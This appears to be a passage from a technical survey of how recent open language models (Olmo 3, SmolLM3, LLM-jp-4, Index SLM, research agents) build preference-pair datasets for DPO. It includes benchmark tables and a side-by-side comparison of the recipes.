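*Olmo 3* also builds pairs without a judge by always choosing Qwen3 32B's response over Qwen3 0.6B's. The final dataset contains both these pairs and the judged ones. The paper compares the steps on a 7B development model, and the table gives that model's average on nine benchmarks and four of the individual scores.

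| Preference data | Average | BBH | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| New generators and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| … with weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| … and the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
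| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The new generators and judge improved chat performance, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points compared with the OLMo 2 data, but the average on the other eight tests fell by 1.7 points. Higher-quality chosen responses and a narrower gap between chosen and rejected responses could produce this pattern, since AlpacaEval 2 depends more on the quality of the chosen response than most benchmarks do.

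Including weak models added 0.9 points to the average, and rejecting the worst response added another 1.1. The developers measured how much each benchmark score varies across repeated evaluations. If those variations are independent, the nine-test average has a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so evaluation noise probably doesn't explain either gain. That figure excludes variation between training runs, which may be larger. The 0.2-point difference between the improved judged pairs and the Qwen pairs is too small to rank them.

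Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best average, but BBH accounts for most of the gain. Compared with the Qwen pairs alone, the combination raised BBH by 17.4 points and the average of the other eight tests by only 1.0. BBH's scoring program finds each answer by matching a text pattern, so a change in how the model presents its answers could explain part of the BBH gain.

The combination also recovered nearly all of the IFEval score lost with the Qwen pairs alone. This supports using more than one source of preference, as do Curci and colleagues' results with single pairs of generators.

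### Conversations with several turns

About 10,000 of the 259,922 prompts in the final Instruct data are multi-turn conversations, which the developers made by extending Tülu 3 prompts. For half of them, a language model wrote follow-up requests. For the other half, the developers added related questions or paraphrases of the prompt, along with answers, before the prompt itself.

In each multi-turn pair, the two conversations differ only in the last turn. If earlier turns differed too, each conversation might be better at a different turn, and a single label could not capture that. In some pairs, GPT-4o wrote the chosen last turn and GPT-3.5 the rejected one. In the others, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen turn and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The developers also limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses, both for these conversations and for ordinary chat.

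### The reasoning version of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering. When its data was built, few open models showed their full reasoning, so the developers could not assemble a varied pool for a judge. They used only Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, this time with reasoning switched on. Because long reasoning takes a lot of compute to generate and train on, they tested prompt mixtures on ordinary short responses, then used the best mixtures for the reasoning data.

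They also compared DPO with SFT on the chosen responses alone. The table gives the average of ten benchmarks and three individual scores for a 7B development model, along with the scores of the two generators.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
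| … after more SFT on the 32B responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| … after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered all ten scores, even though a much stronger model wrote them. The developers suspect that these responses were worse than the reasoning Olmo had already learned from. Differences in filtering may be one reason. For the original SFT data, the developers tested many of the programs and checked that responses followed precise instructions. They did not run these checks on the chosen DPO responses, which they filtered only by topic and for mentions of other developers. Pairing the chosen responses with low-quality rejected ones still made them useful for DPO.

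The full-size 32B models show a similar gain in reasoning:

| Benchmark | Think, before DPO | Think, after DPO | Instruct, before DPO | Instruct, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 8.2 | 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 42.2 | 69.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 29.7 | 36.3 |

Think became worse at following precise instructions on both IFEval and IFBench, a newer test with different constraints. Instruct lost almost nothing on IFEval and gained 6.6 points on IFBench. The judged pairs in the Instruct data may explain the difference, as they seem to in the 7B comparison. The size of Think's loss on IFEval is uncertain because another table in the same report gives its scores as 83.7 and 82.3.

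Reinforcement learning then raised Think's IFEval score to 89.0, reversing the loss. The DPO stage was still useful. In a test with the 7B model, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning gave an average score of 74.1 after DPO and 71.9 directly after SFT. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning after DPO can therefore accept a weakness in the DPO dataset that the later training will correct.

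### SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a similar setup for a 3B model that can answer with or without written reasoning. Its developers reused the Tülu 3 preference data for answers without reasoning. For answers with reasoning, they paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, as Olmo 3's developers did. In the *Research in the Wild* lecture, Geng and Lambert (2026) say the two teams converged on much the same data.

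The SmolLM3 developers used anchored preference optimization (APO), the family of losses behind APO-zero, because it outperformed DPO in their internal tests. Scores improved in mathematics, science, coding, chat and instruction-following. There is no published comparison with other ways of building the pairs, so the gains show that the recipe can work on a small model but not that it beats the alternatives.

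After APO training, however, the model did worse on RULER, a test of using information from long texts. The developers traced the loss mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training. The preference data could not repair it because they had limited that data to 24,000 tokens. They recovered the lost performance by averaging the weights of several APO-trained versions, then mixing in 10% of an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts well.

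### Pairs from the model's own samples

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese and English reasoning models whose developers wanted anyone to be able to reuse their data. They excluded text from OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's Llama models, whose terms restrict or might restrict such reuse, so they could not use a pool like Tülu 3's.

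They built a separate dataset for each of their two models:

1. The SFT model wrote four responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.
2. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness.
3. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. If several tied for lowest, up to two of them became rejected responses in separate pairs.
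4. Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the chosen response scored at least 7 and led by at least 2 points.
5. They dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

Safety prompts had their own 5-point scale, on which the chosen response had to score at least 4 and at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. The process produced 154,561 pairs for the 8B model and 144,131 for the larger one.

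LLM-jp-4 limits the ratio between the lengths of the two answers, while Olmo 3 lets them differ by at most 100 tokens. Answers of 50 and 150 tokens pass Olmo 3's filter, although one is three times as long, while answers of 1,000 and 1,150 tokens fail it. LLM-jp-4's filter rejects the first pair and keeps the second. It was meant to even out the lengths of the final answers, but the loss also sums log-probabilities over the reasoning, so differences in reasoning length can still influence training.

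Sampling from one's own model seems to yield fewer usable pairs as the model gets better at reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, the 8B LLM-jp-4 model produced 2,251 usable pairs at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. The larger model produced 1,328, 750 and 324. The most likely reason is that a model that reasons better more often gets all four answers right, which leaves no wrong answer to contrast with a right one. Olmo 3's developers had the same problem with a pool of strong generators, but they could add weaker ones.

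Liu and colleagues trained for two passes at $\beta=0.5$, five times the common setting. If a pair's log-ratios differ by 5, its weight is 0.08 at this setting and 0.38 at $\beta=0.1$. Pairs the policy has learned therefore lose influence sooner, which probably makes the second pass less risky. Liu and colleagues compare the finished models with other developers' models, so their main results don't isolate DPO's contribution.

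### Refusals in the model's own words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, built preference pairs differently for different skills in a 1.9B chat model from the video company Bilibili. For writing, they sampled responses and scored them with their own reward model, while people wrote and labelled the pairs for instruction-following. Including safety data, the dataset had more than 100,000 pairs.

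For safety, they compared two sources of chosen responses: a collection of refusals written by people, and the SFT model itself with a system prompt that made it refuse. Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too often and forget earlier skills. When trained on its own refusals, the model learned to decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

Li and colleagues attribute this result to the low probability that the SFT model assigned to the human wording. The result resembles that of the speech experiment, where human recordings made a model worse, though those recordings were hardly more intelligible than the model's own speech. In Li and colleagues' comparison, both kinds of chosen response refuse the request, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar text.

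### Pairs for research agents

An agent that searches the web may take dozens of steps before it writes an answer. Zhou and colleagues built about 21,000 pairs for OffSeeker from complete attempts, so DPO also pushed the model away from any sensible steps in a failed attempt.

*Thomson* (2026) describes pairs that each cover a single decision. The developers take a finished research session and pick points that determine what happens next or directly affect the final report. The prompt contains everything up to one of these points, and the chosen and rejected responses are two ways to continue. For example, the chosen response might search for evidence instead of answering immediately, or give a well-sourced summary instead of a poorly sourced one.

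The earlier steps are part of the prompt, so they don't enter the loss. But another model's session may contain situations that the policy would rarely reach by itself. The developers use this DPO stage to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, where it has to deal with the results of its own decisions.

### Problems that papers leave out

Geng and Lambert, who both worked on Olmo 3, list several problems that research on preference data rarely covers. One is a model identifying itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Filtering can help, and Olmo 3's developers removed chosen responses that mentioned other developers from the Think data but did not filter the rejected responses. In the remaining pairs, a wrong name can appear only in the rejected response, so DPO trains the model not to use it. LLM-jp-4's pairs are less likely to have this problem because its own SFT model generated the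 responses, although that model was trained on text from gpt-oss-120b and might have picked up a wrong name there.

Another problem was a model that did better on hallucination tests but seemed to make up more when people talked to it. Geng and Lambert trace this to length bias. If the share of a model's claims that are accurate rises from 95% to 96% while its answers grow from 10 claims to 30, the average answer contains 1.2 errors instead of 0.5, even though an accuracy test would show an improvement.

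Research papers usually start from a fixed SFT model, but in a large project several teams change different stages at the same time. Geng and Lambert describe a case in which one SFT model scored lower than another but was far better after both had gone through DPO, so choosing between them by SFT score would have led to a worse final model. Similarly, the best DPO checkpoint may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3's developers found when they limited answer length.

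Some training failures are unrelated to the preference pairs. The Olmo developers had trouble with the training loss at larger scale, and their fixes included changing how the processors communicated and how the software divided the model among them. A poor result from a large run is therefore weak evidence against a dataset until the developers have ruled out such faults.

### The recipes side by side

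| Model | Generators | Label | Pairing rule | Pairs | Main filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Four of 22 models; its own SFT model in 7% of pairs | GPT-4o's ratings | Best over a random lower-rated response | 271,409 | UltraFeedback prompts that came from TruthfulQA |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, judged pairs | Updated pool, always with weak models | GPT-4.1's ratings | Best over worst | 259,922, including the next row and multi-turn pairs | Length difference over 100 tokens, for chat |
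| Olmo 3 Instruct, two-model pairs | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | Model size | 32B over 0.6B | Included above | Same as above |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, with reasoning | Model size | 32B over 0.6B | 200,000 | Chosen responses that are off topic or mention other developers |
| SmolLM3, reasoning pairs | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, with reasoning | Model size | 32B over 0.6B | Not stated | Limit of 24,000 tokens |
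| LLM-jp-4 8B | Its own SFT model, four samples | gpt-oss-120b's scores | Best over worst | 154,561 | Chosen score below 7, lead below 2, or length ratio over 1.5 |
| Index-1.9B-Chat | Its own SFT model; people for instruction-following | Reward model, people or a rule, depending on the skill | Higher over lower score; refusal over the model's usual response | Over 100,000 | Not stated |
| OffSeeker 8B | Its own SFT model, several attempts | A judge's scores | Top two over bottom two | About 21,000 | Tied scores |
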